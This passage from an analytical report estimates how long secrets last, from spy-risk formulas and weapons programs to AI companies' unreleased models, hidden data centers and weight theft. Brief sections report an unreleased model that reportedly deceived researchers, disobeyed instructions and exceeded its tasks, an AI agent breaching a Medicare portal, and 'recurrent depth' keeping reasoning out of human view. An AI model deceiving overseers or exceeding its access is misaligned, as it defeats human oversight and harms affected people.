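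Quist's formula greatly underestimates the number of spies at Los Alamos. For the couple of thousand people there, it predicts 0.02 spies. Historians know of at least four, which is at least 200 times as many and far outside Quist's factor of ten. The formula appears more accurate for the Manhattan Project as a whole, which hired about 485,000 people. It predicts about five spies, and historians know of others besides those at Los Alamos. But the formula is supposed to count only people who know the secret, and most of the project's workers did not.

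The formula probably fails here because it assumes that everyone with a clearance is equally likely to spy. Soviet intelligence had much more reason to recruit a physicist at Los Alamos than a bricklayer at Hanford. Foreign spies try hardest to reach the people who know the most valuable secrets, so an average across everyone with a clearance will underestimate the risk to those secrets.

Quist's formula also doesn't specify a time period. A 1 percent chance of betrayal would be alarming over a week but negligible over a century.

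### From a yearly risk to a lifetime

Calculating a secret's lifetime from a risk requires a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a secret still intact will be exposed. If the hazard stays constant at *h* per year, the chance that a secret survives for *t* years is e^(−*ht*). The median lifetime, by which half of such secrets have come out, is ln 2 ÷ *h*, or about 0.693 ÷ *h*. A hazard of 0.1 a year therefore gives a median of about seven years. If Quist's one in 100,000 were a yearly risk per person, a secret shared by 1,000 people would have a hazard of 0.01 a year and a median lifetime of about 69 years.

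Even if the hazard were known perfectly, it would be little help in predicting how long a particular secret will last. With a median of seven years, one secret in 20 would come out within about six months, and one in 20 would last 30 years or more. The task force's advice looks sensible by the same arithmetic. If secrets last five years on average, about 18 percent of them end in the first year, which is a large risk to take with vital information.

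The hazard may not be constant. It probably rises when a program hires thousands of people or starts flying its aircraft outside a guarded range. But assuming a constant hazard worked fairly well for the only large group of secrets anyone has measured, the 207 software flaws RAND studied. Given their average life of 6.9 years, a constant hazard predicts that a quarter would become public within 2 years and a quarter would stay secret for more than 9.6 years. The actual figures were about 1.5 and 9.5 years.

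### Grimes's model

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) gives the best-known formula for the hazard. Grimes wanted to show that people could not have kept quiet about a faked moon landing or a suppressed cure for cancer. His model covers only exposure by insiders, whether deliberate or accidental.

Suppose each of *N* people independently has a probability *p* of exposing the secret in a given year. The chance that none of them exposes it that year is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Grimes used this as the yearly hazard, which makes the median lifetime ln 2 ÷ [1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*] years.

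He then needed a value for *p*, so he worked backward from three real scandals:

- Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed the NSA's PRISM program for collecting internet users' data in 2013.
- In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis in Alabama and withheld treatment. Peter Buxtun exposed it in 1972.
- Frederic Whitehurst exposed unsound forensic work at the FBI in 1998.

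Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50 percent chance of coming out by the time it did. The table gives the resulting minimum for *p* and the median lifetime it implies for a secret shared by 1,000 people.

| Case | People | Years hidden | Yearly risk per person (*p*) | Median for 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ | 170 years |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10⁻⁶ | 165 years |
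| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.2 years |

Grimes based his predictions on his lowest estimate of the leak rate per person, to give the imagined conspirators every advantage. That is cautious for someone arguing that a conspiracy would fail, but it is the most optimistic choice available for someone who needs a secret to last. At that rate, about 1,250 people could keep a secret for ten years with a 5 percent risk of exposure, compared with only about 20 at his highest estimate.

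The Soviet biological weapons program is a useful test because Biopreparat reportedly had 30,000 employees, the same number that Grimes used for the NSA. With his lowest value of *p*, a secret shared by that many people has a median life of six years and about a 16 percent chance of lasting 16 years, which is how long the Soviet program stayed hidden from Western intelligence. With his highest value, the chance of lasting that long is less than one in a million. But many of Biopreparat's employees did not know what they were working on, so far fewer people could have exposed it.

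### Why the formula never goes below eight months

Grimes's formula mistakenly uses the probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* as a rate, which matters for large groups. A rate can be greater than 1, but this expression cannot, so the median lifetime of a secret can never fall below ln 2 years, or 0.69 years, even if every person on Earth knows it.

The correct hazard for the group is −*N* × ln(1 − *p*), which is almost exactly *N* × *p* when *p* is small. For 1,000 people the mistake makes little difference. It leaves the 170 years unchanged and lengthens the shorter median from 2.8 years to 3.2. Grimes calculated that a moon landing hoax involving the 411,000 people NASA employed at its peak in 1965 would have a 95 percent chance of exposure after 3.68 years. With the same *p* and the correct hazard, it would reach 95 percent after 1.8 years. His formula cannot give an answer below three years,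 so his four largest imaginary conspiracies all reach 95 percent after 3.15 to 3.7 years, although some involve far more people than others.

The model's estimate of how long a secret will last depends on whether risk is counted by the week or by the year, and it should not. Grimes (2021) later used the same model with a weekly risk instead of a yearly one in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. He calculated that a secret shared by 2.1 million telecommunications workers would have an even chance of coming out within five weeks. The yearly version gives 36 weeks for the same people and practically the same risk per person.

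Readers quickly noticed a different mistake in the 2016 paper. Grimes also modeled secrets whose keepers gradually die, and in some of his graphs the chance that such a secret had already come out rose for years and then fell. A reader comment, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), compared this to dead patients coming back to life. This happened because Grimes put a changing hazard into an equation that works only for a constant one.

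Grimes published corrected equations five weeks after the paper, in *Correction* (2016). His main results did not change, because they assumed a constant number of people. The correction still used the same expression for the hazard, so the minimum of 0.69 years remained.

### Who counts as knowing

In the same online discussion, Martin Robbins objected that nobody could derive a general value of *p* from three cases, one of which gave a result more than 50 times higher than the other two. The paper's editor, Chris Bauch, replied that three estimates were better than none. Bauch is right, but a range from three years to 170 is little help to anyone planning around a secret.

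The number of people is just as uncertain. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that Grimes used the size of whole institutions, although far fewer people would have known the secret. Grimes did this deliberately, because counting too many people lowers the estimated chance that each one will leak. But if only 300 of the NSA's 30,000 employees knew about PRISM, *p* is 100 times higher, and the median for a secret shared by 1,000 people drops from 170 years to about two. Estimating *p* from total staff and then applying it only to the people who know a secret therefore greatly overestimates how long it will last.

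Hagen also rejects the 25 years that Grimes gave for Tuskegee. Grimes counted from 1947, when he judged that the study had become unethical because doctors were withholding penicillin. But the Public Health Service had been deceiving the men since 1932, which gives a duration of 40 years. Using 40 years lowers *p* to about 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ and raises the median for 1,000 people to 266 years. It may be better to drop the case, because the researchers published their results in medical journals throughout, so the study was hidden from its victims much more than from other doctors.

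Hagen also objects to Grimes's assumption that any leak is enough to expose a secret. This objection is weaker, because Grimes calculated *p* from three secrets that did come out, so his figure already measures successful exposures and not every attempt. Hagen does show that many leaks fail to expose a secret. In 2006, for example, a technician named Mark Klein alleged that AT&T was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, and little came of it, whereas Snowden succeeded because he had documents.

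The more serious omission is what outsiders do. Radar, cameras or air samplers revealed a third of the secrets for which it is reasonably clear how a rival found out, without anyone having to talk. Outsiders can also make the same discovery independently. Hazards from separate causes add together, so the largest one usually determines how long a secret lasts. Suppose 1,000 very discreet people share a scientific secret that would have a median life of 170 years if only they could reveal it. If outside scientists would rediscover it at a rate of 0.1 a year, the median falls to under seven years, and making the insiders even more discreet would hardly help.

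### Secrets missing from the record

The record includes only secrets that have been discovered, which makes secrets look shorter-lived than they are. Grimes accepted that this survivorship bias might have made his values of *p* too high, but he thought his other assumptions more than offset it.

A researcher may also know of some secrets that are still intact, as RAND did with more than half of its software flaws. Leaving them out would make the average life too short, and so would treating them as ending on the last day of the study. If the hazard is constant, the researcher can estimate it by dividing the number of exposures by the total time that all the secrets stayed hidden. Intact secrets then add to the total time but not to the number of exposures.

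The 30 programs with a date of public exposure stayed secret for a total of roughly 160 years, if Have Blue's secrecy ended with Harold Brown's announcement in 1980. That gives a hazard of 0.19 a year and a median lifetime of 3.7 years. Seven of the secrets were revealed by their owners. Counting those as unfinished leaves 23 exposures, a hazard of 0.14 a year, and a median lifetime of just under five years.

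The undiscovered programs could matter much more. If there were ten, each hidden for 20 years so far, they would add 200 years of secrecy and no exposures, and the median would rise to about 11 years. Ten is arbitrary, and nobody outside the governments concerned knows whether it is too high or too low, but Tacit Blue shows that such programs can exist.

Other gaps in the record make secrets seem to last longer than they do. Historians will count a secret as intact if a rival discovered it and said nothing, and they have little reason to write about a program that leaked in its first week.

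### Do secrets now end sooner?

*The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* (Swire, 2015) argues that intelligence secrets that might once have lasted 25 or 50 years now tend to come out much earlier. Peter Swire is a law professor who served on the group that reviewed American surveillance for President Obama after Snowden's disclosures. A half-life is a median lifetime, although Swire seems to use the term loosely. His Just Security article previewing the paper, published under the same title, does not give a half-life for any period.

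Swire offers three reasons for the decline. Computers and the internet make it easier to copy secrets, publish them and piece them together from small clues. Daniel Ellsberg had to persuade newspapers to print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, but WikiLeaks could put files online by itself. Intelligence agencies also depend on contractors and technologists who feel less loyalty to them. Nobody Swire spoke to at the agencies considered Snowden a whistleblower, while a leader at a large Silicon Valley company guessed that more than 90 percent of its employees did. Finally, the agencies now break into the same phones and networks that ordinary citizens use, which gives targets a chance to detect the intrusion and insiders a stronger motive to tell the public.

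In *Delayed Disclosure*, Aldrich and Moran also blame technology and uncommitted contractors, and expect the trend to speed up. Joseph and Poznansky's *Media technology, covert action, and the politics of exposure* (2018) argues that phones and internet access make covert operations more likely to come out, and that leaders therefore tend to avoid them in well-connected countries. If so, the operations that still take place are those that are easier to hide, and a simple count of exposures would understate the effect of technology.

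Swire's reasons are plausible, but his evidence does not show that secrets used to last longer. His main example is the theft of personnel records on 22 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, disclosed in 2015. It shows that hackers can steal millions of records at once, but not how long a typical secret lasts. His figure of 25 years for the past comes from the rules on when agencies must declassify documents, but many Cold War secrets came out long before their planned release. The public learned about the U-2's spy flights in under five years and the KH-11 in 20 months. Comparing old declassification dates with new leaks would make secrets seem to last less long than they used to, even if nothing had changed.

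The 30 dated programs seem to support him only if one compares the older and newer ones without adjustment. The 18 that began before 1990 stayed hidden from the public for a median of just under four years, and the 12 that began later for just over two. But a program that began in 2010 can be on the list only if it became public within 16 years, while one from 1960 has had more than 60 years. Leaving out the older programs that stayed hidden for more than ten years reduces their median to two years and eight months. The median for the newer programs is also two years and eight months if one leaves out China's three missile silo fields, which researchers found in quick succession.

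A sample this small cannot rule out a decline in how long secrets last, especially in signals intelligence, which is Swire's main subject and hardly appears on the list. Outsiders do have new ways to uncover secrets, as the silo fields show. A proper test would compare similar secrets from, say, the 1980s and the 2010s, but the longest-lived secrets of the 2010s have not come out yet.

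## How long have AI companies kept new capabilities to themselves?

AI companies have kept new capabilities from the public for between a few days and about nine months, in the few cases where outsiders know roughly when the company first had the capability. The weapons programs stayed secret for a median of three years. Most of the AI cases have no known starting date because companies rarely say when they finished training a model.

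The table measures time from the earliest date by which a company is known to have had the capability in an internal model, meaning one it uses or tests but has not released. All the cases come from two American rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic. A rival counts as having matched a capability once it publicly shows roughly equal performance, though it may have reached that level privately earlier.

| Capability | Company had it by | Months hidden from the public | Months from first report to confirmation | Months until a rival matched it |
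|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Aug 2022 | 7 | None | 19 (12 from release) |
| Reasoning models | Nov 2023 | Unknown | 10 | 14 (4 from release) |
| Olympiad mathematics | July 2025 | Under 1 | None | Under 1 |
| Faster pretraining progress | Feb 2026 | 9 | None | Unknown |
| First Mythos model | Mar 2026 | Unknown | None | Unknown |
| Weaknesses in cryptography | Summer 2026 | 3 to 6 | Under 1 | Unclear |
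| GPT-6.1 Astra | Sept 2026 | Unknown | None | Unknown |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Nov 2026 | Unknown | None | Unknown |
| Two proofs in December 2026 | Dec 2026 | Unknown | None | Unknown |

### GPT-4 and the first reasoning models

OpenAI says it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent the months before its release on 14 March 2023 testing it and making it safer. Bill Gates watched it answer biology exam questions in September 2022. Microsoft built it into the Bing search engine, which it began opening to the public on 7 February 2023. Microsoft did not confirm until five weeks later that Bing ran on GPT-4, so people had been chatting with the model without knowing it.

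People expected a GPT-4 to follow GPT-3, so the main thing OpenAI kept secret was how capable it was. OpenAI also refused to publish the model's size or training method, citing competition and safety. Rivals still caught up, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, is usually counted as the first model to match GPT-4.

Reasoning models work through a problem in many steps before they answer. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* gives "sometime around 2023-2024" as its best guess for when OpenAI began training models this way. On 22 November 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI had a project called Q*, which could solve grade-school math problems and which some OpenAI staff considered a possible breakthrough. A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the report an "unfortunate leak" and declined to explain it. By the usual account, Q* led to o1-preview,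 the first reasoning model that OpenAI released, on 12 September 2024.

For almost ten months, the public had only a code name and a vague description that nobody outside OpenAI could check, much like the readers of Aviation Week's early report on the Jumpseat satellite. Rivals learned far more from the release, including that longer thinking improved results. On launch day, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that o1 thought for seconds but that the company aimed for versions that would think for "hours, days, even weeks" (quoted in *o1*, 2024). OpenAI still hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly to stop competitors from training on it.

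That gained OpenAI little time. The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model in November 2024. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which was about as good as o1, and published the model weights and a description of how it trained them. OpenAI later said it suspected DeepSeek of having trained on OpenAI's outputs. The four months from release are a better measure of OpenAI's lead than the 14 months from the Reuters report, because the system of November 2023 was probably much weaker than o1.

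### The olympiad model

On 19 July 2025, days after contestants sat the International Mathematical Olympiad, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI launched a different model, GPT-5, in early August. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), an essay by Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney in AI Frontiers, pointed out that the public would have to wait months for the olympiad model.

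Google DeepMind announced the same score two days after OpenAI, too soon to have copied the result, so both companies must have had the capability at about the same time. Outsiders could see this only because both had entered their models for the same exam. If each company had chosen when to announce its progress, one might have seemed months ahead. The table may exaggerate the longer leads for this reason, since it compares what companies chose to show. By late November, DeepSeek had also reached gold-medal level, with a model that anyone could download.

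### Two models exposed before release

In March 2026, Anthropic left descriptions of an unreleased model called Claude Mythos in a data store that anyone could search. Fortune (2026) found them and was first to report them, on 26 March. Anthropic confirmed that the model existed and called it "a step change" and the most capable it had built. By contrast, the Pentagon took more than two years to acknowledge the F-117 after reporters identified it.

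Anthropic had less to lose by admitting the truth. Some customers were already trying the model, and the exposed files included a draft blog post about it, so the leak may have ended the secrecy only a few weeks early. Anthropic also had a reason besides secrecy for holding the model back. According to The Decoder, the drafts described Mythos as "very expensive for us to serve," and Anthropic was trying to make it more efficient before a general release.

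The leak came from a misconfiguration and exposed close to 3,000 files. Days later, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). None of the weapons programs dated in this report was exposed by its owner leaving files where anyone could read them.

The public heard about GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI canceled it. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to release version 6.1 in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes version 6.1 as a major improvement, especially at working without human help. In tests, though, it reportedly disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the cancellation on 28 September.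 OpenAI confirmed the same day that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

OpenAI was testing a considerably better model within weeks of launching its best public one. Without the *Journal*'s report, outsiders might never have known that OpenAI had built a version 6.1 rather than skipping the number.

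### Capabilities revealed by proofs

A company can also reveal what an internal model can do by publishing the model's work. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased research version of its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had gone unproved for more than 150 years. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settled another famous question, the invariant subspace problem. An internal model had found the argument, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

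OpenAI followed with six papers dated 4 December. They disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure (the structure that determines how calculus works on a space). OpenAI also released a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the checker accepted the central theorem, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

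Publishing a proof is a safer way to demonstrate a secret capability than most governments have had. Anyone can check the proof, so a company can't rig it the way American officials planned to rig their missile defense tests in the 1980s. The proof also reveals almost nothing about how the company built the model, so a rival learns that such a model is possible but still has to work out how to build one. Outsiders still have to trust the company about how much of the work the model did, because Lean checks whether the proof is correct, not who came up with it.

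The proofs are less useful for timing, because each gives only the latest date by which the model must have existed. A model that proved a theorem in November could have been running since the summer, and the company could have spent some of the time since then checking the result.

### How far ahead the internal models are

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published in Axios on 24 November, draws on more than two dozen sources. They said Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models "far more powerful" than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Some of the models had been difficult or impossible to control in tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

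Many of these sources were worried about safety, which may have led them to overstate how powerful the models were. But there were a lot of them, at two competing companies, and the mathematics published before and after the article supports what they said. Neither company denied the gap. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and an OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. Nobody put a number on the gap, so "far more powerful" could mean six months of progress or two years.

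OpenAI had published a rough measurement two days earlier. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, gives OpenAI's record of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It uses log-perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text it has not seen. Log-perplexity is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word or piece of a word that actually came next. A lower score means better predictions.

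*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, by Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analyzes how 13 models released since GPT-3.5 and one internal model scored on OpenAI's own code. They fitted two straight lines to the released models' scores and found a sharp bend in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afward, seven times as fast. This means the probability a model typically gave to the correct next piece of text used to rise by about 2 percent a year and now rises by about 17 percent.

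The public therefore learned of the acceleration about nine months after it began. The true delay was probably longer, because the chart plots released models by their release dates, and OpenAI must have seen the scores before then. Anyone could use the released models and notice that they were improving, but outsiders could not tell which part of the training was responsible, and many had believed that pretraining had stopped producing gains. Raschka (2026), who had argued the opposite, welcomed the figures in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* as "great and rare transparency" from a closed company.

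In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the chart as showing a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest public model, and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the internal model. This is good evidence that OpenAI has a better model than those it sells, but weak evidence of how much better. Pretraining is only part of what makes a model capable. By the same measure, GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4, but OpenAI had made it far more useful by improving the later stages of training. The test also used little text, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the bend may be an artifact of the measurement.

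Pachocki admitted that publishing the scores "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand." He published them anyway because he wanted AI companies to agree on safety standards and thought they needed a common measure of progress. President Carter acknowledged that the United States had spy satellites for a similar reason, to win support for an arms treaty.

### The cryptographic weaknesses

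The AI case closest to a classified program began in the summer of 2026, when AI companies started privately telling the US government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three companies did so: OpenAI, Anthropic and, to a lesser extent, Google. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause the work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all of them paused.

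"The secret held for months," VandeHei writes, and then it came apart within a week:

- On 2 December the NSA publicly urged organizations to move to newer encryption. Its announcement referred to the discoveries.
- On 3 December the *New York Times* reported the request for a pause, which the NSA had made weeks earlier. By then people online were already speculating that Anthropic had broken a major cipher, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.
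- On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that they had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models.

The public therefore did not know about the weaknesses for three to six months, depending on when in the summer the conversations began. This estimate excludes any time between the discoveries and the first report to the government. In the joint statement, Anthropic (2026) says the companies reported "promptly," but they are withholding the exact dates and their methods. The weaknesses do not affect the newer encryption standards, which use different mathematics, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

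IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis to themselves for at least 14 years. This time, two AI companies separately found weaknesses within a few months of each other at most. They have not said whether they found the same ones, so they may not have duplicated each other's work as British and American researchers did with public-key cryptography. But the timing suggests that neither company had much of a lead over the other. It is unknown whether a Chinese company or intelligence service has found anything similar.

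The companies also worked closely with government officials to decide what to disclose and when. VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies had expected.

### Incidents disclosed late

Companies can be slower to admit that something went wrong. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks by operating software) breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The government was not told until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable."

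An older case took longer to become public. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and obtained information about how its researchers designed their models. OpenAI reportedly told its staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public. The *New York Times* revealed the breach in July 2024, about 15 months after the staff were told.

These delays measure how long companies hid events, not capabilities, so they are not in the table. They are still useful because both companies had an obvious motive to stay silent, and the 15-month delay is longer than any in the table. An internal model that acts on other people's computers can also be discovered through those actions, as Stuxnet was. Mills reports that unreleased models were behind some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But the Australian case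 suggests that the victim may not know who the intruder was until the developer admits responsibility.

### Companies that did not want to hide, and models nobody has heard of

In most of these cases the company was not trying very hard to keep its secret. OpenAI was preparing GPT-4 for sale during the seven months it stayed hidden, and the company announced the olympiad result within days because it was good publicity. The times in the table mostly measure how long it takes to test and launch a product, or to write up a proof. As with the aircraft that the Air Force chose to unveil, they are minimums for how long the secrets could have been kept.

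Companies may soon have more reason to keep new models to themselves. Acharya and Delaney argued in AI Frontiers that a company whose model can speed up AI research has good reason not to sell it to competitors. They expected the gap between internal and public models to widen, and thought some important systems might never be released. METR had objected in January 2025, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, that companies were developing models in secret and announcing them only on release, which exposed the public to undisclosed risks. It conceded in a footnote that keeping a model's existence secret gives some protection against theft.

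Outsiders have occasionally glimpsed how many models companies keep to themselves. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal language models belonging to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Many were probably variants of one another, and few would have been worth hiding. More seriously, the US government has "rejected or pulled back several models" after secret reviews, according to VandeHei. He does not name them, and hardly anyone outside the companies and the government can know what they could do.

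## Is an AI capability harder or easier to hide than a weapon?

An AI secret could be a government project that outsiders do not know exists, as the Manhattan Project was, or a model at a well-known company that can do far more than outsiders realize. A very large secret project would be harder to hide than most weapons programs because it could use more electricity than New York City. A new capability at a known company is easier to hide from satellites than any weapon because the building does not change. But hundreds of people may know about it, and any of them could take a job with a competitor.

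### What a hidden project would leave to find

AI companies train their models on specialized chips in data centers. The chips turn almost all of their electricity into heat, so a large site needs rows of cooling machines on the roof or around the building, where satellites can photograph them. Researchers at Epoch AI, a nonprofit, count the cooling units and their fans at the largest sites to estimate how much power each site uses, and from that how many chips it holds, as 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* explains. The cooling estimate can be too high or too low by a factor of two. The researchers also use building permits and other local records. They found the gas turbines for xAI's Colossus 2 site in Memphis, Tennessee, which the company had put across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster.

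By late November 2026 Epoch AI was tracking 96 sites, whose computers could draw 15.1 gigawatts between them. The largest was a 1,037-megawatt data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses. Colossus 2 came second with 946 megawatts.

In November 2025, Epoch AI's list of data centers covered only about 15 percent of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. Epoch AI warns that some sites are too obscure for it to find, and that the many sites under 100 megawatts could together hold a lot of computing power.

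A secret AI project on the scale of the Apollo program would be too big to miss. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that the United States could build a project with computing power equal to about 27 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, by the end of 2027 if it pooled privately owned chips and spent the same share of its economy on AI as it did on Apollo. The project would need 7.4 gigawatts, about seven times as much as New Carlisle and more than New York City uses on average.

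Berg and Ho assumed a single site because that would be the hardest to power, and they did not specify how secret the project would be. Splitting the project across many sites would make it only somewhat easier to hide, since keeping each one under 100 megawatts would take at least 74 sites. The project would also absorb most of the country's AI chips, and the companies that had been using them would notice.

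### A smaller project might be enough

A disclosure in December 2026 showed that many outsiders had overestimated how much computing a leading model needs. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Four days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had put leading models at roughly 10²⁷, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The training run that Berg and Ho imagined would take 2 × 10²⁹ operations, more than 2,000 times as many as most of those Claude models.

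An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40 percent of that. At that rate, about 29,000 of the chips could complete 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. By Berg and Ho's figures for price and power, the chips would cost around $1.3 billion and draw about 40 megawatts.

| | Power |
|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations in 100 days on H100s | About 40 megawatts |
| Size below which Epoch AI's list is patchy | 100 megawatts |
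| Colossus 2 | 946 megawatts |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 megawatts |
| Berg and Ho's national project | 7,400 megawatts |

Epoch AI could easily miss a 40-megawatt site, and a secret project might not need its own site. Colossus 2 has the computing power of 1.1 million H100s, so on paper it could do the same training in under three days. Satellites would show the building but not what its computers were working on, much as they showed Biopreparat's factories but not what was growing in the tanks. The tenants of a known data center are also sometimes secret.

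The news worried people who want governments to limit AI by treaty, because most such proposals rely on monitoring large data centers. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called it "really bad news" for treaty supporters and noted that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. Another commenter concluded that covert projects are easier than the supporters of one such plan had assumed.

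Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan had written "most," so Anthropic's strongest models may have taken more computing. He estimated that if Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the methods Anthropic has developed since could produce an equally good model with about 10²⁶. These are one commenter's guesses, but they suggest that hidden projects need less computing than they used to.

However, the final training run uses only part of a leading company's computing power. Its researchers also run experiments, many of which fail, and Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI alone was using 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power for research, training and serving its customers. A secret project could probably manage with a small site if it had stolen or read about the right methods,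 but it would need far more computing power to discover them itself. It is therefore much easier to follow the leaders in secret than to overtake them.

Even so, a larger project could find enough computing power. By the same estimate, the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power, and a government could rent some of the rest through an ordinary company.

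### Staff who know and staff who leave

Weapons programs vet their workers and can have them prosecuted for talking, whereas AI companies mostly rely on confidentiality agreements and the threat of a lawsuit. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most agreements that would stop employees from joining a competitor. Google DeepMind, based in London, has reportedly paid some departing researchers not to work for up to a year. The company presumably expects much of what they know to be out of date by then.

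An internal model is hard to confine to a few people, because the company benefits from it mainly by using it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code by May 2026. If Anthropic gave its best model only to a few trusted staff, its other programmers would have to use a worse one. Secrecy limited the Air Force's use of the F-117 in a similar way.

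Some insiders are already willing to talk, as Axios found in November 2026. But its sources revealed very little about what the models could do and nothing about how the companies had built them.

Those details can leak too, because an AI method sometimes fits into a phrase. In early September 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, *The Information* reported that the model used "recurrent depth." An ordinary language model passes its data through a stack of layers once for each word or piece of a word. With recurrent depth, the data goes through some of the same layers several times. This can save computing power, but it also means that part of the model's reasoning never appears as text that a person could read, according to Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*

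OpenAI's researchers said they had limited how much Astra used recurrent depth. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies, which they expected to adopt the technique and take it further. The idea had been in the research literature for years, so a rival learned from the two-word leak only that OpenAI had found it worth using in a leading model. The rival would still have to work out which layers to repeat and how to keep the training stable. But it could test the idea on the chips it already had, whereas copying a stealth aircraft takes new factories.

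### Theft

Someone who steals a model's weights has the model. A trillion weights at one byte each fit on a drive the size of a matchbox. The Soviet Union had to build reactors before it could use the plans its spies brought from Los Alamos, but a thief with enough chips could run a stolen model within days.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) lists 38 ways to steal a model and defines five levels of security by the attackers that each should usually stop:

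| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and company insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence services |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

A model that could break widely used encryption would surely be a top-priority target for several intelligence services, so it would need level 5 security. RAND judged that level 5 was not yet possible, and that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it.

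Companies have had trouble with much weaker attackers. By the usual account, the Google engineer Linwei Ding began copying files about its AI chips and supercomputers in May 2022, while secretly working with Chinese companies. He took more than a thousand files over about a year, and Google did not find out until late 2023. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Ding took no weights, but he was an ordinary insider, the kind of thief that level 3 should stop. The hacker who got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 was also apparently a private individual.

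A secret stolen by a rival can stay hidden from everyone else. A government that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep quiet, and the company might keep believing that nobody else had it, as the CIA did for months after Kampiles sold the KH-11 manual. But a thief who takes only the weights does not get the training data or methods, and so would have to steal the next model as well.

### What companies choose to reveal

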